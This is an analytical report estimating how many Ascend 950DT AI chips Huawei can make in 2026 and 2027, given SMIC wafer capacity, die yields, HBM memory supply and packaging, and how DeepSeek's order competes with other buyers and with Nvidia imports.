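Making 7 nm chips with DUV also takes more machine time than with EUV. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says a modern 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps. With DUV, about a dozen layers need two to four exposures each. The report estimates that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. A factory short of lithography machines would therefore make only half to two-thirds as many wafers in the same number of machine hours.

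### The export controls and what changed in 2026

The Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019. The United States introduced broad controls on chipmaking equipment in 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan later added their own. The Dutch rules now require licences for advanced immersion DUV machines, but they reached their present scope only in September 2024. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department also restricted software that helps adapt DUV machines for multi-patterning.

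Chinese companies used the time to stock up on immersion machines. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that they bought about 90 suitable ones in 2024 alone, each capable of up to 2.4 million exposures a year. At roughly 100 exposures per wafer, those machines could in theory process about 2 million wafers a year, though many of them probably make older chips.

These equipment controls appear not to have changed in 2026. In January, however, the United States began to review licence applications for certain finished AI chips case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That affects which foreign chips DeepSeek can buy, but not what SMIC can make.

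A bill called the MATCH Act could make SMIC's position much worse. The Next Web reports that the bill would end sales of immersion DUV machines to China and ban servicing of machines already there. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before the United States enforced its own. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the 150 days would run until late May 2027. SMIC could then start having trouble with its machines in the second half of 2027, when Huawei may still be filling DeepSeek's order.

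The MATCH Act was still a proposal on 4 December, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026), and the Dutch prime minister had called it "extremely unwise". *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders were preparing to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The MATCH Act may be one of them.

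### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

A single defect, such as a broken line or a speck of dust, can ruin a die. Large dies are more likely to contain one. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of dies without any is

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

A die's area times the defect density is the average number of defects it will have, and the exponential gives the chance that it has none.

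SMIC doesn't publish its defect density. To illustrate how die size affects yield, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chips work. The chip's area is 137 mm², or 1.37 cm², so the defect density would be −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per cm². A 400 mm² die would then have 1.04 defects on average and a yield of exp(−1.04), or 35%. A 665 mm² die would have 1.73 defects on average and a yield of 18%.

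The table applies these illustrative yields to a standard 300 mm wafer. The number of dies per wafer is approximate and allows for the incomplete dies at the edge.

| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 compute die | about 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C compute die | about 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |

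The Ascend 910C and 950 each have two compute dies, of about 665 mm² each in the 910C and about 400 mm² each in the 950. One wafer provides enough dies for seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. That is about three and a half times as many chips, a larger increase than the 40% reduction in silicon per chip would give by itself. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei switched to smaller dies. The increase matters more for the 950 because Huawei depends on SMIC for its dies, whereas it could use dies from TSMC in the 910C.

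The true yield could be quite different. The 70% is an assumption, and SMIC made the Kirin 9020 on N+2, an older process than N+3. If N+3 has twice as many defects, only about 12% of the 950's dies would be flawless. But the formula counts every die with a defect as a loss, and Huawei can often still use such a die by switching off the faulty core. It sells versions of the 950 with 28 active cores as well as 32, which suggests it does this.

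TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) was more pessimistic. The firm, which also examined a phone chip made on N+3, concluded in March that low yields would make the process unviable for large data-centre chips. That may be true for a company free to choose its supplier, but Huawei does not have that choice, and it has been making the 950PR in volume since early 2026 even though low yields make the chips expensive.

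### The end of the TSMC dies

Earlier Ascend chips depended heavily on foreign dies. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025, which would take about 1.3 million dies before any packaging losses.

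A September 2025 forecast had the stock of 910C dies running out within nine months, or by about June 2026. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei also uses it up in 2026. This doesn't take any parts from DeepSeek's order, because the 950 has a different compute die. However, to keep making the 910C, Huawei would need new dies from SMIC, and each 910C would use as much wafer as three or four 950s. Huawei would do better to use up the old dies and put all its new wafers into the 950.

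### Phone chips and other AI chips

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on its 7 nm and finer lines at the end of 2025. They expect 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these estimates conservative. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors on these lines, including the latest, the Kirin 9030, which uses the N+3 process.

At the illustrative yields, Huawei gives up about 13 phone chips for every Ascend 950 it makes. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC devoted a fairly small share of its capacity to Ascend dies because phone chips made better business sense. They also argued that Huawei could quickly make more Ascend dies by making fewer phone chips. China would still have plenty of phones, since Xiaomi and Oppo can have their processors made at TSMC. The decision is largely Huawei's, though it would lose phone sales.

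It has less influence over SMIC's other customers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said in November that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least the middle of 2028. He added that computing chips could stay scarce even after AI memory supply catches up with demand (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

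This is good evidence that SMIC is busy, but weaker evidence of a shortage of 950 dies. The 93.7% includes SMIC's older production lines, and the AI-related products Zhao credited for the strong third quarter were power, specialty memory and controller chips. N+3 capacity may also grow. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, on government instructions, and Huawei is building its own factories.

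The 950PR and 950DT use the same dies, and every 950PR contains two that could have gone into a 950DT with the right memory. Making PRs doesn't reduce the number of DTs Huawei can make as long as it has more dies than fast memory, but if dies ran short, it would have to choose which version to make. The next-generation Ascend 960 will add to the demand for dies. Epoch AI expects it to stay on N+3 and to get most of its extra performance from larger dies or more of them. If the 960 is to do twice the work on the same process, it could need about twice as much silicon. Huawei plans to release the SuperPoD built from it in the fourth quarter of 2027.

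### Losses in packaging

An assembly company finishes a 950DT by attaching four dies and four memory stacks to the interposer, then mounting the assembly on a larger base that connects it to the circuit board. A poor contact, or warping as the materials heat and cool, can ruin the package even if every part worked beforehand.

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages for earlier Ascend chips worked. If each of the eight parts in a package were equally likely to fail, that would mean a success rate of a little over 97% per part. At the same 80% yield, assembly companies would have to start 200,000 packages to deliver the 160,000 chips DeepSeek ordered. They would use 400,000 compute dies and 800,000 memory stacks, and lose 160,000 of those stacks in failed packages.

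A higher packaging yield would therefore ease the memory shortage. If the yield rose from 80% to 90%, the same 800,000 memory stacks would be enough for 180,000 finished chips.

China has a large packaging industry, led by companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, and Epoch AI counts packaging among the country's strengths. None of the reporting on DeepSeek's order attributes the shortage to packaging. Still, the 950DT is probably harder to package than the 950PR. If the PR's memory is ordinary DRAM some distance from the compute dies, as Epoch AI suspects, it doesn't need connections as dense as the DT's. Huawei could therefore have trouble packaging DTs even if it packages PRs smoothly.

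### From packages to SuperPoDs

Huawei must then mount the packages on boards with processors, power supplies and network connections, and install the boards in cabinets. In the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, each compute cabinet holds 64 chips. Sixteen cabinets form a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups make up the full machine of 8,192. DeepSeek's order would fill about 19.5 SuperPoDs, or 2,500 compute cabinets, not counting any cabinets for network switches.

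The network depends on optical links, in which small modules turn electrical signals into light and back. A network this large needs many switches and modules, which use power, take up space and sometimes fail. Some of these parts may come from abroad. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made the switch chips in Huawei's previous large system, the CloudMatrix 384, for shell companies, and that Huawei was stockpiling them. If the Atlas 950 also needs foreign switch chips, stricter enforcement of export controls could delay whole systems even after their accelerators are finished.

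Cooling is also a large part of system assembly. An Ascend chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat. At 500 watts each, the 64 chips in one cabinet would produce 32 kilowatts. Equipment this dense usually needs liquid cooling, with a metal plate on every chip and pipes that installers must test for leaks.

Epoch AI thinks the difficulty of assembling such large systems is underrated and notes that Nvidia had manufacturing problems with racks of only 72 chips. But it gives no evidence that assembly limits Huawei's output now. Huawei can evidently build a group of 1,024 chips. The demonstration system described in ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) has that many in 16 compute cabinets, and the Shanghai cluster that opened in September has room for the same number. Linking eight such groups is harder, but problems there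 needn't delay DeepSeek much, because it reportedly wants the chips for inference and could start by using smaller groups.

### Whether memory or logic is the limit

Epoch AI's estimates can't show whether compute dies or packaging will limit output, because they assume that memory is the limit. If either ran out first, the estimates would be too high. *The Lithography Loophole* calls logic, the part of the chip that computes, the most consequential of China's bottlenecks, but that judgement is about how hard the technology is to copy. According to the same report, China's existing machines should be able to print the 1.6 million dies that Huawei was aiming for in 2026.

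DeepSeek's order would use a much larger share of the likely HBM supply than of SMIC's advanced wafer capacity. With the illustrative yield of 35% and packaging losses of 20%, its compute dies would take about 7,900 wafers. SMIC could process at least 540,000 wafers on its 7 nm and finer lines in 2026 even if it added no capacity after the end of 2025, so the order would need about 1.5% of that. On Epoch AI's assumptions about memory, the order would take roughly 62,000 HBM wafers, about half of what CXMT and XMC are likely to supply for all Chinese accelerators finished in 2026.

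Patel and colleagues found a similar imbalance. They calculated that SMIC would have enough capacity for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, while Chinese-made memory would be enough for about 300,000. At the illustrative yield of 14 working dies per wafer, 60,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 5 million 910Cs a year. This is close to their figure for SMIC, so the defect density in the example is probably close to what they assumed.

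Huawei's plans for the 950PR are stronger evidence that a lack of dies isn't what limits 950DT production. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, which would contain 1.5 million of the same dies that the 950DT needs. If dies were the limit, Huawei could make fewer PRs and use the dies to make DTs for customers such as DeepSeek. The shortage must come from something that the DT needs and the PR doesn't. Fast memory is the obvious candidate, but the DT's more difficult packaging could also be the cause.

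Compute dies could still limit production if Huawei gets far fewer N+3 wafers than SMIC's total capacity suggests. If it received 5,000 wafers a month for the 950 and only 12% of the dies worked, it could make about 36,000 chips a month, or 430,000 a year, counting both the PR and DT. Huawei reportedly planned to make far more PRs alone in 2026, so it is probably getting more wafers or better yields this year. In 2027 the shortage is likely to shift from memory towards compute dies, as CXMT makes more memory and the Ascend 960 begins to compete for the same wafers.

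## How many 950DT chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, out of roughly 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds. It worked this out by estimating how many chips Huawei could equip with memory from each of its sources. Some of these estimates have much better support than others.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
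| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower DRAM, probably from CXMT | Press report of Huawei's plan |
| 910C | 280,000 | Samsung HBM bought in 2024 | Model of the remaining stock |
| 910C | 150,000 | More of the same stock, spared by smuggling in 2025 | Speculative model |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | Model of wafer production |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | Speculative model |

Half of the total comes from a reported plan and half from the model. Smuggled memory accounts directly or indirectly for 230,000 chips, including a quarter of the 950DTs.

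### The 950PR and the 910C

Epoch AI cites Tom's Hardware for its figure of 750,000 950PRs. A Reuters story carried by RTHK, *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), had already given the same number in March, attributing it to two insiders. Reuters repeated it a month later in a story carried by The Manila Times, *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026). These reports probably all go back to the same few people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

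The insiders were describing a plan for the 950PR, which was not yet in mass production. They expected that to begin in April, with full-scale shipments in the second half of the year. To meet the plan, Huawei would have to make an average of about 83,000 950PRs a month from April to December. Epoch AI checked only that CXMT makes enough ordinary memory for hundreds of thousands of these chips.

An error here would change the total but not the number of 950DTs, as long as the two chips use different memory. Reuters' sources suggested they do, saying that the 950PR uses conventional DDR memory and that a more expensive version has HBM.

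The number of 910Cs depends on how much of the 2024 HBM stockpile was left. Huawei's assumed 80% share came to 10.4 million stacks. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. At a packaging yield of 80%, those chips used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield. Epoch AI also assumes that some of the 910Cs made in 2025 used smuggled HBM, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 in 2026.

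A small change in the starting figures greatly changes what remains. If Huawei had received 70% of the original stacks instead of 80%, the old stock would be enough for only 150,000 910Cs, down from 280,000. This sensitivity matters for the 950DT because the best-known check on the model compares only the total for all Ascend chips.

### The 950DT

The figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory is based on the forecast of CXMT's wafer production. Huawei's share of the HBM wafers used in accelerators finished in 2026, plus XMC's output, is about 94,000 wafers. For Huawei to make 240,000 chips from them, each wafer would have to yield about ten memory stacks that end up in working accelerators.

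Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's computing output in 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of its confidence intervals, the share reaches 6%. If Nvidia produces the median estimate of 23 million H100-equivalents, 6% would be about 1.4 million, over 50% more than Huawei's median. But this range covers all Ascend chips together and partly reflects uncertainty about Nvidia's output, so it can't be turned into a range for the 950DT.

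A rough range comes from changing one assumption at a time and leaving the others as they are.

| Changed assumption | 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 240,000 |
| Huawei gets 60% of CXMT's HBM instead of 75% | about 200,000 |
| CXMT reaches 17,500 HBM wafers a month in December instead of 30,000 | about 185,000 |
| A chip takes eight months from memory wafer to completion instead of five | about 165,000 |

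If CXMT achieved only half of its planned increase, Huawei would lose less than a quarter of the chips, because memory from wafers started after July won't be in finished accelerators until 2027. Huawei would lose more, almost a third of the chips, if production took three months longer.

The estimate could also be too low. If a quarter more of CXMT's stacks worked than in the model, Huawei would have enough Chinese memory for 300,000 chips. But the lower numbers look more likely, because CXMT was reportedly still struggling to produce HBM in volume in the autumn.

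### 96 GB or 144 GB

All these figures assume that every 950DT made in 2026 has 96 GB of memory. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would then contain about 23 million GB, enough for only 160,000 chips with 144 GB each, which happens to be the size of DeepSeek's order.

Even 160,000 is probably too high, because taller stacks fail more often. Under SemiAnalysis's yield assumptions, these extra losses would limit Huawei to about 134,000 of the larger chips. The table adds smuggled memory and assumes the same number of smuggled gigabytes whichever version Huawei makes.

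| Version | With Chinese HBM | With smuggled HBM | Total in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 96 GB | 240,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| Equal numbers of each | 192,000 | 64,000 | 256,000 |
| All 144 GB | 160,000 | 53,000 | 213,000 |
| All 144 GB, with the extra stacking losses | 134,000 | 53,000 | 187,000 |

The version DeepSeek ordered is not public. If it chose the 144 GB version, the order would use as much memory as 240,000 of the 96 GB chips, or more with the extra losses. Huawei has a strong reason to steer customers towards the 96 GB version while memory is scarce.

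### What the other estimates add

Bloomberg's sources expected 950DT output in the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, and Channel Insider makes clear that this was the total for all customers. This is the most useful comparison for the 950DT because Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter, while Epoch AI calculated its number from wafers. The two estimates are consistent, but Bloomberg's range is so vague that almost any plausible result would fit it. The range includes both 213,000 and 320,000 chips, so it can't be used to determine which version Huawei is making.

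The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, and Epoch AI notes that this closely matches its own model's total. But half of that total is the reported plan for the 950PR, which the newspaper's figure may well include too. If so, the match tests only the combined estimate for the other 750,000 chips, not the estimate for each type.

A different split would also pass that test. In September 2025, Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). With 750,000 950PRs, that would leave just 150,000 950DTs in a total of 1.5 million. The cryptocurrency site CryptoRank's account of the plan mentions a goal of about 100,000 950DTs. The site is a weak source, and the plan is more than a year old. To make 600,000 910Cs, Huawei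 would also need more old HBM than it probably has left. Still, the *Journal*'s total could be right even if Huawei made less than half the number of 950DTs estimated in the model.

In the 2025 plan, Huawei was also aiming for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. The 910C and the 950 each have two compute dies, so 1.5 million chips would need 3 million. The planned 910Cs alone would have used 1.2 million of the 1.6 million. Either Huawei raised its plans sharply over the following months, as the later report of 750,000 950PRs suggests, or some of the newer figures are too optimistic.

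*China high-end AI accelerator market 2026*, by the Taiwanese technology research firm DIGITIMES, forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026 and that Huawei will take more than half the market. Half of those shipments would be about 1.06 million chips, while 1.5 million would be 71%. The forecast also implies that Chinese companies shipped about 900,000 in total in 2025, when Huawei alone made 800,000 by Epoch AI's estimate. DIGITIMES's figures may be lower because it leaves out some chips that it doesn't consider high-end, or because its estimate for Huawei is lower.

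SemiAnalysis's forecast of 805,000 Ascend units for 2025 (Patel et al.) is very close to Epoch AI's estimate. However, it isn't an independent check on the model, because the model takes CXMT's wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis and uses the same stockpile figure. If SemiAnalysis is wrong about CXMT, the 950DT estimate is wrong too.

Huawei has confirmed the shortage. SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the company's September conference, says Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu, admitted the company couldn't meet demand even within China. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) also describes an admission that supply could not keep up. These reports support Bloomberg's account of a long wait, but they don't help to choose between the figures of 150,000 and 320,000 chips.

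None of these estimates accounts for Huawei's output in the last three months of 2026, when most of the year's 950DTs were due. Together, they make a total of about 150,000 to 320,000 chips more likely than a higher one. The total would reach the upper end only if CXMT did well, Huawei obtained a lot of smuggled memory, and nearly all the chips had 96 GB.

### A year's output and a monthly rate

An output of 240,000 chips in 2026 averages 20,000 a month, but the number Huawei can make rises during the year because CXMT is making more HBM every month. On the model's assumptions, Huawei had enough Chinese memory for about 11,000 950DTs in January and will have enough for about 40,000 in December. At December's rate, Huawei could make about 480,000 a year, twice as many as in 2026, without further growth.

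Dividing the year's total by only the months in which Huawei made the chip would overstate the monthly rate it could sustain. Huawei originally planned to release the 950DT in the fourth quarter, although in June it was preparing to offer it on its cloud service in August, according to TrendForce. If Huawei assembled all 320,000 between August and December, it would have made 64,000 a month, but some of those chips would have used memory saved from earlier in the year. The HBM that reached Huawei in the first half was enough for about 67,000 950DTs. In January Huawei would have to rely on newly delivered HBM, including smuggled HBM, which would support 40,000 to 50,000 chips a month.

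The production rate at the end of 2026 therefore matters more than the year's total for anyone waiting for chips in 2027. If Huawei made only 150,000 in 2026 because CXMT started three months late but then expanded as planned, Huawei could still make far more in 2027. If the cause was CXMT's yields, output could stay low.

### Planned, made, shipped and installed chips

Estimates of Huawei's output often differ because they count chips at different stages. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR refers to planned shipments. Epoch AI's 1.5 million is the number of chips Huawei could finish in 2026 with the memory it has, while the *Journal*'s 1.5 million is the number Huawei expected to ship. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 chips, most of which Huawei has probably not made yet.

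A chip that Huawei finishes on 20 December counts towards its 2026 production even if it ships in January and a customer starts using it in March. When production is growing quickly, the numbers of chips made, shipped and in use can differ widely. In the model, December accounts for about a sixth of the 950DTs that Huawei makes with Chinese memory in 2026. If chips take a month to ship, none of those count as 2026 shipments. In its broader statistics on chip components, Epoch AI corrects for manufacturing times and for chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not yet recorded as sales, but these corrections require detailed company accounts.

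Installed chips are in some ways easier for outsiders to estimate, because data centres are visible from space. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a profile of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, supplied by 910B and 910C chips. That would be about 100,000 chips if all were 910Cs, and more if many were 910Bs. Huawei could have made them over several years, so the total is weak evidence of its production in any one year.

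The same method could eventually show how many 950DTs DeepSeek has installed, but it would be slow to reveal a shortage, because a finished hall with its cooling running could still lack half its chips. The 950DT clusters known to be in service are far too small to test the production estimates. One with room for 1,024 chips would hold only about 0.3% of 320,000.

### Production in 2027

Memory for many more 950DTs should be available in 2027. If CXMT expands as SemiAnalysis expects and Huawei's share falls to 70%, about 310,000 wafers of Chinese HBM would go into Huawei accelerators finished that year, more than three times as many as in 2026. At the same yields, that would be enough memory for about 790,000 950DTs with 96 GB each or 530,000 with 144 GB, and for more if yields improve.

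Huawei is unlikely to use all of that memory for the 950DT. It will launch the successor, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT has 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is three times as much memory as the smaller version of the 950DT, which has 96 GB. If Huawei put all its Chinese HBM into the 960DT, it could make only about 260,000. If it split the memory equally, it could make about 395,000 950DTs of that version and 130,000 960DTs. This assumes that CXMT can make memory suitable for both chips, which is doubtful for the faster 960DT.

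SETN reports that Huawei has cut the planned size of its new 960 SuperPoD from 15,488 chips to 4,096, and that experts blamed limited production and a shortage of HBM. A smaller system is also easier to build and to keep running, so the HBM shortage may not be the only reason. Huawei can sell several small systems as easily as one large one, so the change doesn't show how many chips it will make.

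The highest published numbers for 2027 come from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which assumed that Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. These were very aggressive assumptions rather than forecasts, meant to show that Huawei would still remain far behind Nvidia. The think tank also assumed 800,000 chips for 2025, which it called double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now considers 800,000 the most likely figure for that year, so outsiders have evidently underestimated Huawei before. In 2025, though, Huawei could draw on a large stock of foreign memory, which it can't do for the 950DT.

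How many 950DTs Huawei can make in 2027 will depend heavily on where it gets memory for the 960DT. Huawei has reportedly told customers that the new chip will mostly use HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. If it can get enough of that HBM, nearly all the Chinese supply could go into 950DTs. Otherwise, each 960DT built with Chinese HBM will use as much memory as three of the smaller 950DTs.

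## Competing buyers, allocation and price

DeepSeek has to share Huawei's output with other customers, and its own V4 model attracted many of them. In late April 2026, days after V4's release, sources told Reuters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were asking Huawei about new orders for Ascend 950 chips. Cloud companies and firms that rent out accelerators were also trying to place orders, according to The Manila Times' version of the story. V4's licence lets anyone run it, and the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Tencent offered it to customers on the first day, so these companies probably want some of the chips to run V4.

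### Who wants which version

The April report gave no order sizes, and the performance and production details it gave were for the 950PR. ByteDance and Alibaba had been planning orders since they tested 950PR samples earlier in the year, when the 950DT was still months from release. As long as the two versions use different memory, 950PR orders don't take chips from DeepSeek.

They do suggest that demand for the 950DT will follow. A company that uses 950PRs for prefill, as Huawei recommends, needs another chip for decode, and the 950DT is the obvious choice. If the buyers of the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei planned for 2026 wanted one 950DT for every three 950PRs, they would need 250,000 950DTs. They could also run decode on their 950PRs, but more slowly.

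| Buyer | Version | Reported quantity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 950DT | At least 160,000 |
| ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba | Mainly 950PR so far | None |
| Cloud and chip-rental firms | Not stated | None |
| Huawei's own cloud | 950 series, including the 950DT | None |
| Shanghai cluster | 950DT | Up to 1,024 |
| Shantou cluster for foreign users | 950DT | None, but its budget would buy about 4,000 |

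The last figure is an upper limit based on the cluster's cost, which ServerNews gives as 1 billion yuan. That would pay for 4,000 chips at September's price of 250,000 yuan each if Huawei and its partners had spent nothing on the building, network or cooling. Even 4,000 chips would be 2.5% of DeepSeek's order, so foreign demand is a small part of the competition for now.

Telecom carriers and state-backed computing centres have bought Ascend chips for years and will probably want the 950DT too, but reports on the chip give no figures for these buyers. Other model developers are also building on a large scale. Zhipu has built a data centre of about one gigawatt with Chinese chips, and part of it is already running, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in 华侨网's *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为昇腾950DT* (2026). The article doesn't name the chips' maker.

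DeepSeek's site is in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap electricity and a cold climate. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei also have data centres or projects there. People's Daily Online reported that by the end of June, developers had signed contracts for 89 data-centre projects in the city, worth more than 500 billion yuan in total. Some of these data centres will hold ordinary servers, but many will need accelerators at about the same time as DeepSeek.

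A source who knew about Huawei's production told Bloomberg that China could have several clusters of this size by the time DeepSeek's opens, according to a Ukrainian translation of the report, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026). Three such clusters would need 480,000 chips, a year's output at the rate that Epoch AI's model implies for December 2026. The source therefore seems to expect strong competition and much higher production, although the other clusters could use different Ascend chips.

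### Nvidia's position in China

Chinese companies would need far fewer Ascend chips if they could buy freely from Nvidia. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with US export controls. The US government blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in the summer, but Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

The H200 is much more capable than the H20. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and Washington later approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China's import policy then became the main obstacle. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible, even though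 more companies had obtained US licences.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 chips in August, after Beijing started granting import licences case by case. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its US licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

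On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping its licensed Hopper data-centre products, which include the H20 and H200, to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, gives the same account of the call. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

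About 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large-scale imports, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales had covered the whole stock, each chip would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales in other quarters or regions, or the sources' number may be too high.

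The stock could make a large difference to DeepSeek even if the true number is much smaller. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so 600,000 of them are 600,000 H100-equivalents, compared with a little over 80,000 at most for DeepSeek's order. That is about two-thirds of the total computing capacity Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce in 2026. If Beijing let these chips in, the internet companies would need the 950DT less, and DeepSeek could move up the queue without Huawei making more chips. Beijing is holding them back to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Part of DeepSeek's wait therefore results from Chinese policy, although US controls limit Huawei's production.

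Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in May that the company had largely conceded the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Channel Insider. The investment firm Bernstein expects Huawei to have more than half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8%. The Chinese technology commentary *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (AI钦天监, 2026) cites that forecast but argues that Chinese companies are still short of computing capacity and are looking for it wherever they can.

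### Other ways to get computing capacity

The largest internet companies have several alternatives to Huawei. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards for over $35 billion, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026). Nvidia told customers it could not guarantee delivery. Companies would be unlikely to buy millions of these graphics cards if they could get enough of the better accelerators built for large data centres.

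Some companies rent capacity abroad, where US and Chinese restrictions limit them less. AI钦天监 cites a *Financial Times* report that Tencent has agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle for five years, for about $7 billion. ByteDance plans to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, with a combined rated computing power about equal to that of all 160,000 of DeepSeek's 950DTs. But companies can't use foreign capacity for everything, because some Chinese customers need their data to stay in China. Washington could also tighten the rules for foreign data centres.

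Other Chinese chipmakers also meet some of the demand that might otherwise fall on Huawei. ByteDance reportedly plans to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Shanghai company (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*). That is almost a third of the number DeepSeek ordered. Analysts quoted in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?* (Liu, 2026) expected several second-tier firms to benefit from ByteDance's spending. Alibaba has its own chip unit, T-Head, and Tencent supports the chipmaker Enflame. If Bernstein is right about Huawei and Nvidia, all other suppliers together have at most about 40% of the market.

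These companies can't fully replace Huawei, however. Several of them need the same Chinese HBM and SMIC wafers, so a chip that Cambricon or T-Head makes can leave Huawei with fewer parts. Their chips may also be less suitable for some models. In April, Ascend 950 chips were the only Chinese ones that could calculate in certain compressed number formats, The Manila Times reported. A customer that can't use these formats needs more chips for the same work.

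### How Huawei might divide its output

Huawei has not said how it decides who gets chips first, but it may give priority to customers who can supply their own HBM. The Information reported that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own, which would let it build their chips without taking scarce memory from anyone else. That would favour companies with money and purchasing contacts abroad, or with good relations with CXMT, such as Alibaba.

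DeepSeek reportedly asked Chinese officials to encourage Huawei to deliver faster. The officials could help because they decide how many H200s enter the country and have influence over state-owned buyers of Ascend chips, which could agree to wait. Their response has not been reported. They may have had reason to refuse, since carriers and public computing centres want chips too.

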